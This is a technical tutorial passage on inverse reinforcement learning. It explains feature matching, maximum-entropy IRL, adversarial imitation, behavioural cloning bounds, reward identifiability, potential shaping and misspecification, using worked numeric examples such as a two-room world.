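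In the grid world, which had a true reward, the method came close to the demonstrator's performance after a few recorded trajectories, far fewer than the methods that copied actions needed. The theoretical guarantee requires many more. With 64 features, it takes about 100,000 trajectories to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the gap from the demonstrator's performance is at most a tenth of the largest possible value. This number grows with the number of features but does not depend on the number of states.

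### A game between policy and reward

Syed and Schapire (2007) recast the task as a game. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses the reward under which that policy falls furthest short of the demonstrator. The policy player wants to minimise this shortfall:

min over π, max over r, of [ value of the demonstrator under r − value of π under r ]

The set of permitted rewards affects what the learner does when it can outperform the demonstrator. As Ho and Ermon describe it, Syed and Schapire allow only weighted averages of basis rewards, with no negative weights. Suppose a demonstrator collects 5 units of speed and 5 of safety, and another policy would collect 6 and 7. Abbeel and Ng allow negative weights, so their method treats the surplus as a mismatch and aims for 5 and 5. Under Syed and Schapire's restriction, more speed or safety never lowers the reward, so the second policy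 is better by at least 1 whatever the weights are. Their method therefore requires the designer to know in advance that speed and safety are both good.

The two players can't both play their best response in every round. With the 80/20 demonstrator, the learner would alternate between the two actions forever. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) describes two remedies. Either the reward changes gradually while the policy responds fully to it, or the reward responds fully while the policy optimises the average of all rewards so far. Both require solving a complete forward problem in each round.

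### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Maximum-entropy IRL lets the reward change gradually. It minimises the dual function g(r), whose slope with respect to r(s,a) is the occupancy of the soft-optimal policy minus that of the demonstrator. The update therefore raises the reward of whatever the learner does too rarely and lowers the reward of whatever it does too often:

new r(s,a) = r(s,a) + step size × [ ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_r(s,a) ]

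Here ρ_r is the occupancy measure of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Ho and Ermon call this dual ascent because they write the problem in terms of costs rather than rewards, which turns the minimum into a maximum.

For the 80/20 demonstrator, both rewards start at 0 and the step size is 1. The learner takes each action half the time, so the first reward rises by 0.3 and the second falls by 0.3, leaving them 0.6 apart.

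| Updates made | Reward difference | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 1.083 | 0.747 |
| 4 | 1.189 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 1.256 | 0.778 |
| Limit | 1.386 | 0.800 |

Near the limit, each update removes about a third of the remaining error. The limit of ln 4 reflects how often the demonstrator chose each action, unlike the 1.41 from feature matching.

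### Why the inner loop is expensive

Each row of that table took one line of arithmetic, because the example has a single decision. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, a row would require the values of 65,536 state-action pairs. Value iteration, a standard method, updates all of these values in repeated sweeps. With the grid's discount factor of 0.99, each sweep removes 1% of the error. Reducing the error a thousandfold therefore takes about 690 sweeps, or 45 million updates for one candidate reward and 1.35 billion for thirty.

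This calculation assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Swamy and colleagues prove that when the learner has to discover them by trial and error, in some environments the standard IRL loops need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon (the number of steps in a run) to reach even half the optimal value. For example, a maze with two choices at each of 30 junctions has about a billion routes. If only one exit is rewarded, a learner without guidance may have to try a large share of them. The demonstrations already contain the right route, but the standard loops use them only to choose the reward and then search for the route from scratch.

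### Taking one small step at a time

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning alternates between two small updates instead of solving the forward problem to completion. The first trains a classifier D(s,a) to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. The second adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward −ln D(s,a), which is high where the learner's behaviour looks like the demonstrator's.

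Suppose the learner takes each of two actions half the time, while the demonstrator takes the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. The best classifier gives the first action a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.385 of having come from the learner, and the second 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.714. The resulting rewards are 0.956 and 0.336, which push the learner towards the first action. Once the learner matches the demonstrator's 80/20 split, the best classifier gives both actions a probability of 0.5, and the rewards are equal. Training therefore ends with a good policy but no informative reward. Adversarial IRL addresses this defect by changing the form of the classifier.

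Ho and Ermon compared the method with copying and with feature matching on nine simulated control tasks. These are the average scores on four of them, with the smallest set of demonstrations they tried:

| Task and number of demonstrations | Demonstrator | Copying actions | Feature matching | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah, 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
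| Ant, 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

Feature matching did worse on Ant than random actions, which scored −70. On Reacher, a task of moving an arm to a target, the adversarial method scored −67 with four demonstrations, below both random actions at −43 and copying at −11.

Adversarial imitation needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. On Humanoid, the learner had 80 demonstrations of about 50 steps each, or about 4,000 steps in total, and took 75 million steps of its own. Ho and Ermon say that reinforcement learning had needed a comparable amount of practice to train the demonstrator from the true reward. The method therefore needs about as much practice as solving one forward problem, instead of many.

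These results are now mainly of historical interest. By 2023, Swamy and colleagues were using a much-improved version of the adversarial method as their baseline, with a different measure of mismatch and newer policy optimisers. They found that with 25 full demonstrations, simple copying matched the demonstrator on their simulated walking tasks, so they made the tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones. They also cite autonomous driving as an application where IRL methods were producing leading results in 2022.

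### One function for reward and policy

Inverse soft-Q learning, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the inner loop by changing the unknown. Instead of guessing a reward and computing its Q-values, the learner searches over Q directly. Any Q determines soft values V and a policy, as before, and rearranging the definition of Q gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′)

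The policy is automatically soft-optimal for the reward, so there is no forward problem left to solve. Direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human comparisons, relies on a similar substitution. Inserting the formula for r into the dual function gives

g = Σ D(s) V(s) − Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) ]

Because the demonstrator's occupancies satisfy the flow constraints, the expression simplifies to −Σ ρ_E(s,a) ln π(a | s), which doesn't contain the transition probabilities. Minimising it makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible under π. With exact data and no restriction on the reward, maximum-entropy IRL is therefore the same as fitting a policy to the demonstrator's actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a general version of this equivalence in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Any advantage of IRL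 over copying must come either from the learner's assumptions about the reward, expressed as a penalty or a limited set of features, or from practice in the environment.

Swamy and colleagues object to learning Q when the goal is to recover the reward. Q depends on the environment's dynamics as well as the reward, so the learner uses data to learn the effect of the dynamics and then has to subtract it. In the two rooms, Q for the door is 9, all of which comes from the later stay in B. The reward for the door is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and an error of 1 in the value of B would change it to 0.9 or −0.9. Swamy and colleagues also doubt that Q-based methods would give a consistent reward for demonstrators who share a goal but act in environments with different dynamics.

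### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. The states in the recordings are the inputs, the demonstrator's actions are the correct answers, and the learner needs neither a reward nor any practice. Its weakness is that the learner's actions determine which states it meets next, so a driving program trained this way that drifts towards the kerb reaches a state that careful drivers never recorded.

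To see how much this can cost, suppose a run lasts T steps and pays at most 1 per step. In states that the demonstrator visits, the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε. In the worst case, the first wrong action leads to states where the learner never recovers. The chance that this happens at step t is at most ε, and the loss is at most the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Adding up all steps gives

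expected loss ≤ ε × [ T + (T − 1) + … + 1 ] = ε T (T + 1) / 2

With ε = 0.001, the bound on the loss is 0.055 for a run of 10 steps and 5.05 for a run of 100, about 92 times as much.

The loss grows only in proportion to T if mistakes are easy to correct. Drifting within a lane is easy to correct, unlike driving off a cliff. When each mistake affects only one step, the expected loss is at most εT, or 0.1 over 100 steps. Another remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the states the learner reaches, as in DAgger, but the demonstrator must then remain available during training.

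More recent theory suggests that the squared penalty may not be inherent to copying. As Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report, Foster and colleagues (2024) measured error over whole trajectories instead of single steps. If a run of T steps departs from the demonstrator's behaviour with probability q, the loss is at most qT. The square appears when q also grows with T, because every step adds another chance of error. Foster and colleagues showed that a measure of discrepancy between whole trajectories shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, provided that the set of candidate policies contains the demonstrator's and is simple enough to learn. Under those conditions, the loss need not grow with the square of T.

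Copying also doesn't teach a learner to compensate for its own flaws, which Swamy and colleagues illustrate with a world of three rows. The demonstrator walks along the middle row, and the goal is to stay out of the bottom one. At step 2, the learner has a 0.1 probability of slipping down a row and staying there. If it copies the demonstrator and goes straight at step 1, it loses about 10 units of reward on average over 100 steps. A learner that practises can find out that moving up at step 1 makes the flaw harmless, because a slip then leads only to the middle row.

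### Starting where the demonstrator has been

Swamy and colleagues start each practice run at a state taken from the demonstrations instead of at the beginning. In one version, the learner first learns what to do at the last step, then at the second-to-last, and so on backwards. In a maze, it would start near the exit and extend the route back one junction at a time, so it would never have to find the exit by chance. The number of interactions it needs then grows polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially.

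If the learner practises only from these restarts, it may fail in states the demonstrator didn't visit, and its worst-case loss grows with T², as it does with copying. Standard IRL starts each run from the beginning and has a worst-case loss proportional to T. The practical algorithm, FILTER, therefore mixes the two kinds of start. It found good policies faster than the improved adversarial baseline on four of five simulated tasks. Compared with starting every run from the demonstrator's states, starting half of them there worked better on the walking tasks but worse in the mazes, where exploration is hardest.

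The method needs an environment that can begin in any chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but a physical robot or a car on a public road usually does not.

### Does the inverse problem need more data?

The amount of data needed depends on what counts as a solution. If any reward that fits the behaviour will do, no data is needed, because the zero reward fits any behaviour. If the aim is a policy as good as the demonstrator's, Abbeel and Ng's bound applies. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) set the most demanding goal, recovering every reward function under which the demonstrator is optimal.

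A formula that goes back to Ng and Russell gives every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. The reward for an action in state s is V(s) minus the expected V of the next state, minus a penalty if the demonstrator never takes that action. V can assign any values to the states, and the penalties can be any non-negative numbers. Only the transition probabilities and the list of actions the demonstrator uses have to come from the data.

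Zhao and colleagues estimate both from recordings, then lower each estimated reward, by more for rarely observed actions. Without this reduction, the estimate could be too high for an action that hardly appears in the data, and a policy optimised for that estimate would favour the action. If the estimate is never above the true reward and is accurate along at least one good policy, the policy that optimises it is nearly as good as that one under the true reward.

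For a single reward function, the number of recordings they need is similar to that for the forward problem with recorded data, and in this sense they call IRL "no harder than standard RL". Estimating all suitable rewards at once multiplies this number by up to the number of states S, so it grows with S². Their lower bound, which no method can beat, grows with S times the smaller of S and the number of actions. Both bounds grow with S² when there are at least as many actions as states, but most problems have far more states than actions. For a grid with 16,384 states and four actions, the bounds differ by a factor of about 4,000, before counting the dependence on the horizon. Whether recovering the full set requires as many recordings as the upper bound suggests remains open.

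Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the soft-optimal demonstrator instead, with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Earlier guarantees for this kind of IRL bounded the excess error in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so guaranteeing a tenfold reduction took 100 times as many demonstrations. They prove that the excess error in behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between trajectory distributions, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many are enough. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, and they also show that no method can improve on this rate when the model is correct and actions have predictable results.

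The rate for the weights uses a scale that counts errors less when they hardly affect behaviour. On an ordinary scale, the reward can be much less certain than the policy. After 10,000 observed choices by the 80/20 demonstrator, the typical error in the estimated reward difference is 0.025. For a demonstrator who takes the first action 99% of the time, the error is 0.10, although the expected divergence in behaviour is the same. The error is larger because the second demonstrator takes the worse action, which is the more informative choice, only 1% of the time.

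IRL has an advantage over copying the demonstrator when a few features describe the reward but the policy is complicated. Copying works better when a few features describe the policy but no permitted reward produces it. If the learned policy will be judged by an unknown reward from the same permitted set, IRL can also guarantee its performance without reproducing all of the demonstrator's behaviour.

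Chance in the environment complicates the choice of IRL method. A driver's recorded journey time depends partly on a lucky run of green lights, and matching average features treats this luck as part of the driver's behaviour. Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood avoids the problem because it scores only the driver's choices, but the optimisation is no longer convex, so a search may stop at a poor solution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute in such environments, even small ones. Their results are purely theoretical, and they call for experiments to test how well the results hold in practice.

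## How much of the reward does behaviour reveal?

More recordings reduce sampling error, but an observer who knew the demonstrator's policy exactly would still be uncertain about the reward. With an entropy bonus, each reward function leads to exactly one policy, but infinitely many reward functions lead to that same policy. They all predict the same behaviour in the environment where the observer collected the data, but some of them lead to very different behaviour if the environment changes.

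### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. For a demonstrator who optimises perfectly, it follows from the pair of linear programs for the forward problem, whose optimal values are equal. The demonstrator's occupancy measure ρ_E is therefore optimal for r exactly when some state values V satisfy two conditions:

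V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) for every s and a

Σ D(s) V(s) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) r(s,a)

Multiplying each state's flow constraint by V(s) and adding them up gives another expression for Σ D(s) V(s). Substituting it turns the second condition into

Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − r(s,a) ] = 0

The first condition prevents any bracket from being negative, so the sum is zero only if the bracket is zero for every action the demonstrator takes. Writing e(s,a) for the bracket gives the whole feasible set:

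r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) − e(s,a)

This is the formula that goes back to Ng and Russell, with arbitrary state values V and a non-negative penalty e for each action the demonstrator never takes. For the person in the two-room world who takes the door at once, the formula gives

r(door) = V(A) − 0.9 × V(B)

r(stairs) = V(A) − 0.9 × V(B) − e(stairs)

r(stay) = 0.1 × V(A) − e(stay)

r(B) = 0.1 × V(B)

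The true rewards correspond to V(A) = 9, V(B) = 10, e(stairs) = 1 and e(stay) = 0.9. With four free numbers for four rewards, the behaviour rules out only rewards that would need a negative penalty. Setting all four numbers to zero gives the all-zero reward, which belongs to every demonstrator's feasible set.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, estimate this set from recordings alone. They prove that, with adequate data, the demonstrator is nearly optimal under every reward in the estimated set, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recordings. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so a reward can meet this guarantee without being informative. To avoid such cases, they suggest choosing the reward that creates the widest performance gap between the demonstrator and a poor policy, such as acting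 at random. This choice is a convention, like the margin in Ng and Russell's program, because the recordings contain no evidence for a wide gap over a narrow one.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping explains much of the freedom in the feasible set. Choose any function Φ(s), called a potential, and add this amount to the reward for each state and action:

γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see that this leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, add up the extra payments along a trajectory:

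[ γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) ] + γ [ γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) ] + γ² [ γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) ] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on. After T steps, only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the person starts. The ranking of policies stays the same. So does the soft-optimal policy, because the entropy bonus doesn't depend on the reward.

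In the two-room example, giving B a potential of 10 and A a potential of 0 changes the reward for taking the door to 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the reward for taking the stairs to −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The reward for staying in A is still 0, and the reward for each step in B becomes 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The total values are still 9 for taking the door, 8.1 for staying one step before taking it, and 8 for taking the stairs. An observer who learned this reward would predict the person's behaviour perfectly but would believe that the person enjoys going through doors and gets nothing from being in B.

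### What soft-optimal behaviour determines

How often a soft-optimal demonstrator takes the worse actions settles the penalties but not the state values, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state. Exactly one reward function has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function:

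r(s,a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′)

λ is the weight on entropy, which is 1 in the two rooms. To check the formula, substitute this reward into the definition of Q, which gives Q(s,a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s). The soft value of the state is then

ln Σ exp Q(s,a) = v(s) + ln Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. The function v therefore satisfies the equation for soft values, which has only one solution, and exp(Q − v) returns π.

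If two rewards produce the same policy, subtracting one from the other cancels the ln π terms and leaves only potential shaping, so shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in this model. Counting the unknowns in Abbeel and Ng's grid gives the same result. The grid has 65,536 rewards to find, but the four probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so a policy supplies only 49,152 independent numbers. That leaves 16,384 numbers undetermined, one for each cell.

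Economists had an equivalent result almost two decades earlier. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving it for dynamic discrete choice models.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) report in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the result depends on the form of the bonus. With some alternatives to entropy, the best policy can avoid an action altogether. An observer then learns only that the action is bad enough to avoid, as with a perfect optimiser. Safety constraints also limit what an observer can learn, because the penalty that enforces a constraint acts like part of the reward. A driver who obeys a speed limit can look like a driver who dislikes speed, and an observer who confuses the two will mispredict how the driver behaves when the limit changes.

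### A door that sticks

The ambiguity is harmless as long as nothing changes. Economists associate the danger of ignoring it with the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policies, so a model fitted to past decisions can't predict the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for wanting to know the reward itself.

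Suppose that the door in the two-room world now sticks, so that pushing it leaves the person in A.

| | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing the door, once | 0 | 9 |
| Taking the stairs, once | −1 | 8 |
| Each step in B | 1 | 0 |
| Total from the door when it opens | 9 | 9 |
| Total from the stairs | 8 | 8 |
| Total from pushing the stuck door forever | 0 | 90 |

A machine with the true reward takes the stairs, as it did when the door was locked. A machine with the learned reward pushes the door forever, because it collects 9 at every step, for a discounted total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. When the door worked, the machine could collect this reward only once.

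A much smaller potential causes the same failure. With a potential of 1 on B, the reward is 0.9 for the door, −0.1 for the stairs and 0.9 for each step in B. Pushing the stuck door forever is then worth 9, still more than the 8 from the stairs.

The failure also depends on treating the learned reward as a function of only the state and action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). For a failed push, which starts and ends in A, this term is 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the machine takes the stairs. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that potential shaping in this form preserves optimal policies in every world.

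But an observer who has only seen the door open has no evidence about the reward for a failed push. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow rewards to depend on the next state and find that this adds structure missing from the analyses of Ng and Russell and of Cao and colleagues. This dependence makes transfer harder. In the original world, behaviour depends only on each action's average reward over the possible next states. If the probabilities of those states change, next-state rewards can always be chosen to keep the old average while producing any new one. For example, a reward of 50 for failed pushes would change nothing while the door works, but would make pushing a stuck door worth 500. Without further assumptions, the old behaviour puts no limit on what the changed action is worth.

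### Observing the same person in different worlds

Watching how someone behaves at the stuck door is also a way to find the true reward. Pushing the door and staying put both lead back to A, so any difference in how often a person does them must come from the actions' immediate rewards. A soft-optimal person with the true reward would do each equally often. With the learned reward, they would push e⁹ ≈ 8,100 times as often as they stayed, so a few minutes of observation would be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

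Cao and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. Suppose that an observer knows a person's soft-optimal policy in two worlds with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. A false reward must differ from the true one by shaping in both worlds, using some potential w in the first and some potential w̃ in the second. The two changes to the reward must be identical:

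w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′ | s,a) w̃(s′) for every s and a

The symbols with a tilde belong to the second world. If this equation forces at least one of the potentials to be constant, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant. There is one equation for each state and action but only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds when the effects of actions vary enough.

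Watching a patient and an impatient version of the same person also works in the two rooms. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, the equation has only constant solutions. If staying in A were impossible, it would also have non-constant solutions, because the door and the stairs both lead to B and the observer would never see anyone choose between the rooms.

A deadline can have the same effect. Suppose the person makes exactly two decisions and nothing that happens afterwards matters. At the second decision, their choices depend only on immediate rewards, so someone with the true reward is as likely to stay in A as to take the door. At the first decision they prefer the door, and an observer can infer the reward for a step in B from the change. Cao and colleagues prove that a known deadline can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every step, the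 observer knows the reward for the final state, and the person's actions lead to a sufficiently wide range of states.

These theorems assume perfect knowledge of the policies. Cao and colleagues warn that with real data, small errors in the observed frequencies can become large errors in the reward if the two worlds are too similar. If the door stuck only once in a hundred pushes, the theorem would still apply, but behaviour would differ so little between the two worlds that the errors would grow about a hundred times as much as with a fully stuck door. Reaching the same precision would take roughly 10,000 times as many observations.

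How much of the reward an observer needs to know depends on how different the new world is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that if any reward function is possible, there are two worlds arbitrarily close to the original such that only the true reward, up to a constant, gives the right behaviour in both. Their 2024 paper, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaces this strict standard with a measure of how much return is lost by using a transferred reward. By that measure, demonstrations from one world are enough for small changes in the transitions, and demonstrations from two sufficiently different worlds are enough for any change.

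In the two-room example, a perfect optimiser with the learned reward of 9 for the door chooses the right action as long as the door sticks less than 5/9 of the time. Above that, the stairs are better under the true reward, but the optimiser still chooses the door.

When demonstrations are hard to obtain, the observer should choose the worlds carefully. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of an object, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with two phases. The observer first requests demonstrations in each available world in turn to estimate the reward roughly. It then calculates how strongly behaviour in each world would respond to changes in the reward, and requests the next demonstration in the world where that response would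 most reduce the remaining uncertainty. For example, after many recordings of a working door, another one adds no information about the potential of B, but a recording of a stuck door adds a lot.

Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the worst loss across the available worlds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the number of worlds. In a world outside that set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how much randomness to expect in the demonstrator's choices. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the demonstrator falls short of the assumed model.

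### Rewards that depend only on the state

We can also narrow the set by assuming that the reward depends on where a person is and not on what they do. This rules out most shaping, which gives different rewards to actions that lead from the same place to different places. For instance, the potential of 10 on B would add 9 for leaving A by the door and 0 for staying there, but a state-only reward must be the same for both actions.

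The observer can check this assumption. The door and the stairs both lead from A to B, so under a state-only reward a soft-optimal person would use them equally often. The person in the example uses the door 46% of the time and the stairs 17%, so no state-only reward fits. If the stairs weren't tiring, a state-only reward would fit, and the observer would correctly learn that a step in B is worth 1 more than a step in A.

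Even when a state-only reward fits the behaviour, others may fit too. Two states are linked if both can be reached in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues prove that, in worlds where every action has a predictable result, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. In worlds with chance, the same holds if each state offers enough actions with sufficiently different effects.

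The two rooms are linked because a person in A can reach either. Mornings and evenings are not linked if they always alternate. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every morning and subtracting 10 from the reward of every evening would then leave behaviour the same, because the changes cancel (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0).

Adversarial IRL, a method by Fu, Luo and Levine, uses the state-only assumption to repair the uninformative reward of generative adversarial imitation. It gives the classifier a fixed form:

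D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / [ exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a | s) ]

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and π is the learner's current policy. The function g is meant to become the reward, and h to absorb any shaping. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, D is one half everywhere and exp f equals π. At that point f still carries information, because it is the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probabilities.

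If the reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V is a solution. Kang proves that the only other solutions add constants to g and h, under four conditions:

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The reward and g depend only on the state | Every shaped reward fits again |
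| Each action has a predictable result | The classifier sees one next state, but the demonstrator's choice reflects the average over all possible ones |
| The data cover all states, and the states are linked | Separate groups of states can each have their own constant |
| The learner matches the demonstrator exactly, and the classifier is flexible enough | f describes the learner's current policy instead of the demonstrator's |

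Kang notes that later versions of the method, which estimate the transition probabilities, can make f compatible with chance in the environment. They still need actions whose effects vary enough to separate the reward from the shaping. The true reward in the two rooms fails the first condition because the stairs are tiring. Adversarial IRL is generally better suited to tasks where only the outcome matters than to those where effort or manner matters too.

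### Adding imperfect demonstrators

People who make mistakes can narrow the feasible set, as long as the observer knows how bad the mistakes are. Suppose a second person takes the stairs, and the observer knows that this earns them at most 1 less reward than the best policy would. The observer already knew from the first person's behaviour that the stairs are no better than the door, and now learns that they are at most 1 worse, a limit that no perfect demonstrator in this world could have provided.

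*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* develops this idea for any number of imperfect demonstrators. Each has a declared limit on their shortfall, and the learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set, and it is certain to shrink the set if the new demonstrator has a low enough limit and spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier one visited. For example, suppose earlier demonstrators covered ten state-action pairs and the new one spends 20% of their discounted time outside them. If rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, any limit below 0.2/10 = 0.02 guarantees that the set shrinks.

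The paper also gives two guarantees for recovering the rewards under which an unseen, perfect demonstrator would be optimal. One applies when some mixture of the imperfect demonstrators behaves almost perfectly. The other allows every demonstrator to be far from perfect, but for each seriously wrong reward it requires a demonstrator whose shortfall is close to the declared limit and would exceed it under that reward. Both guarantees require that no demonstrator's true shortfall exceeds its declared limit. If the observer wrongly believes that the shortfall from taking the stairs is at most 0.5, the set will not contain the true reward.

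Adding demonstrators in the same world can't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so each demonstrator's shortfall stays the same. The learned reward that assigns 9 to the door also puts the stairs exactly 1 behind it, so it would pass any test of this kind. A constant reward would also pass, because no demonstrator falls short under it.

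### Fixing one reward in advance

Magnac and Thesmar's own solution was to declare the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, known in advance. The remaining steps are mechanical. For the anchor action, the soft-optimal policy gives

V(s) = r(s, anchor) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, anchor) V(s′) − ln π(anchor | s)

The state values V are the only unknowns on the right-hand side, so the observer can solve for them and then calculate every other reward. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is engine replacement, whose cost Rust knew.

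Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is right for behaviour in the original world, but in a new world the anchor becomes a factual claim. Suppose an observer of the two rooms chooses staying as the anchor and sets its reward to 0 in both rooms. V(B) is then 0. The person stays in A with probability 0.376, so V(A) = −ln 0.376 / 0.1 ≈ 9.78. The remaining rewards are 9 for the door and 8 for the stairs, the same rewards that make a machine push a stuck door forever. If the observer had known that the reward for staying in B is 1, the same calculation would have returned the true rewards.

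If the anchor is correct, the remaining problem is statistical. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has demonstrations from one environment but only recordings of how a second environment responds to actions. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward in the first environment, freeze it and solve the forward problem in the second, but any error in the reward then passes directly into the new policy's values. In the two rooms, an error of 0.1 in the reward for pushing the door becomes an error of 1 in the value of pushing it forever.

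Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so the reward estimate can still adjust while the learner computes values in the second. With unlimited data, both approaches give the same answer. With limited data, the joint approach cancels the direct effect of small errors in solving the first environment's equation, although sampling errors from both environments remain. The joint approach requires demonstrations that cover the states and actions that matter in the second environment. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. Both approaches start from the same anchor, so neither can correct a false one.

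## What if people do not act as the learner assumes?

Unlike the forward problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires an assumption about how people's rewards lead to their actions. Without one, their actions are not evidence about their rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call this assumption a behavioural model and define it as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. IRL uses this function in reverse to infer the reward function from the policy.

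Potential shaping leaves some ambiguity even when the function is correct. If the function is wrong, the learner may infer the wrong reward, and more recordings of the same kind only increase its confidence in that reward.

### Three standard models

Most IRL methods use one of three behavioural models. They give different readings of the same frequencies, and they predict different behaviour in room A for the same rewards:

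| Model | How the demonstrator chooses | Reward difference inferred from an 80/20 choice | Door, staying and stairs in room A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Takes only actions with the highest Q | 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q assumes perfect choices afterwards | ln 4 / β | 56%, 23%, 21% |
| Maximum causal entropy | Takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes the entropy bonus for later choices | α ln 4 | 46%, 38%, 17% |

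(The last column uses β = 1 and α = 1.)

A perfect optimiser mixes actions only when they are equally good, so the 80% carries no information under the optimality model. Under the other two models, we infer a larger difference in how good the two actions are when the less frequent one is rarer.

In a one-step choice, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy agree whenever β = 1/α. They differ when one choice leads to another. Staying in A leads to another choice between three actions, and maximum causal entropy assigns value to the randomness of that choice, so staying is more frequent than under Boltzmann rationality. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational, and the observer assumes maximum causal entropy but knows the true rewards for the door and for B. The observer correctly infers a reward of −1 for the stairs, but infers −0.52 for staying instead of 0, and so wrongly concludes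 that the person dislikes room A.

### A harmless error and a harmful one

The temperature, 1/β, measures how noisy a Boltzmann-rational person's choices are. In a one-step choice, assuming the wrong temperature, like assuming the wrong entropy weight, only rescales the inferred reward difference, so the learner still identifies the better action. In longer problems, the error rescales the reward and may add potential shaping, but neither changes how the reward ranks policies in the original world. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove this for both the temperature and the entropy weight α in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

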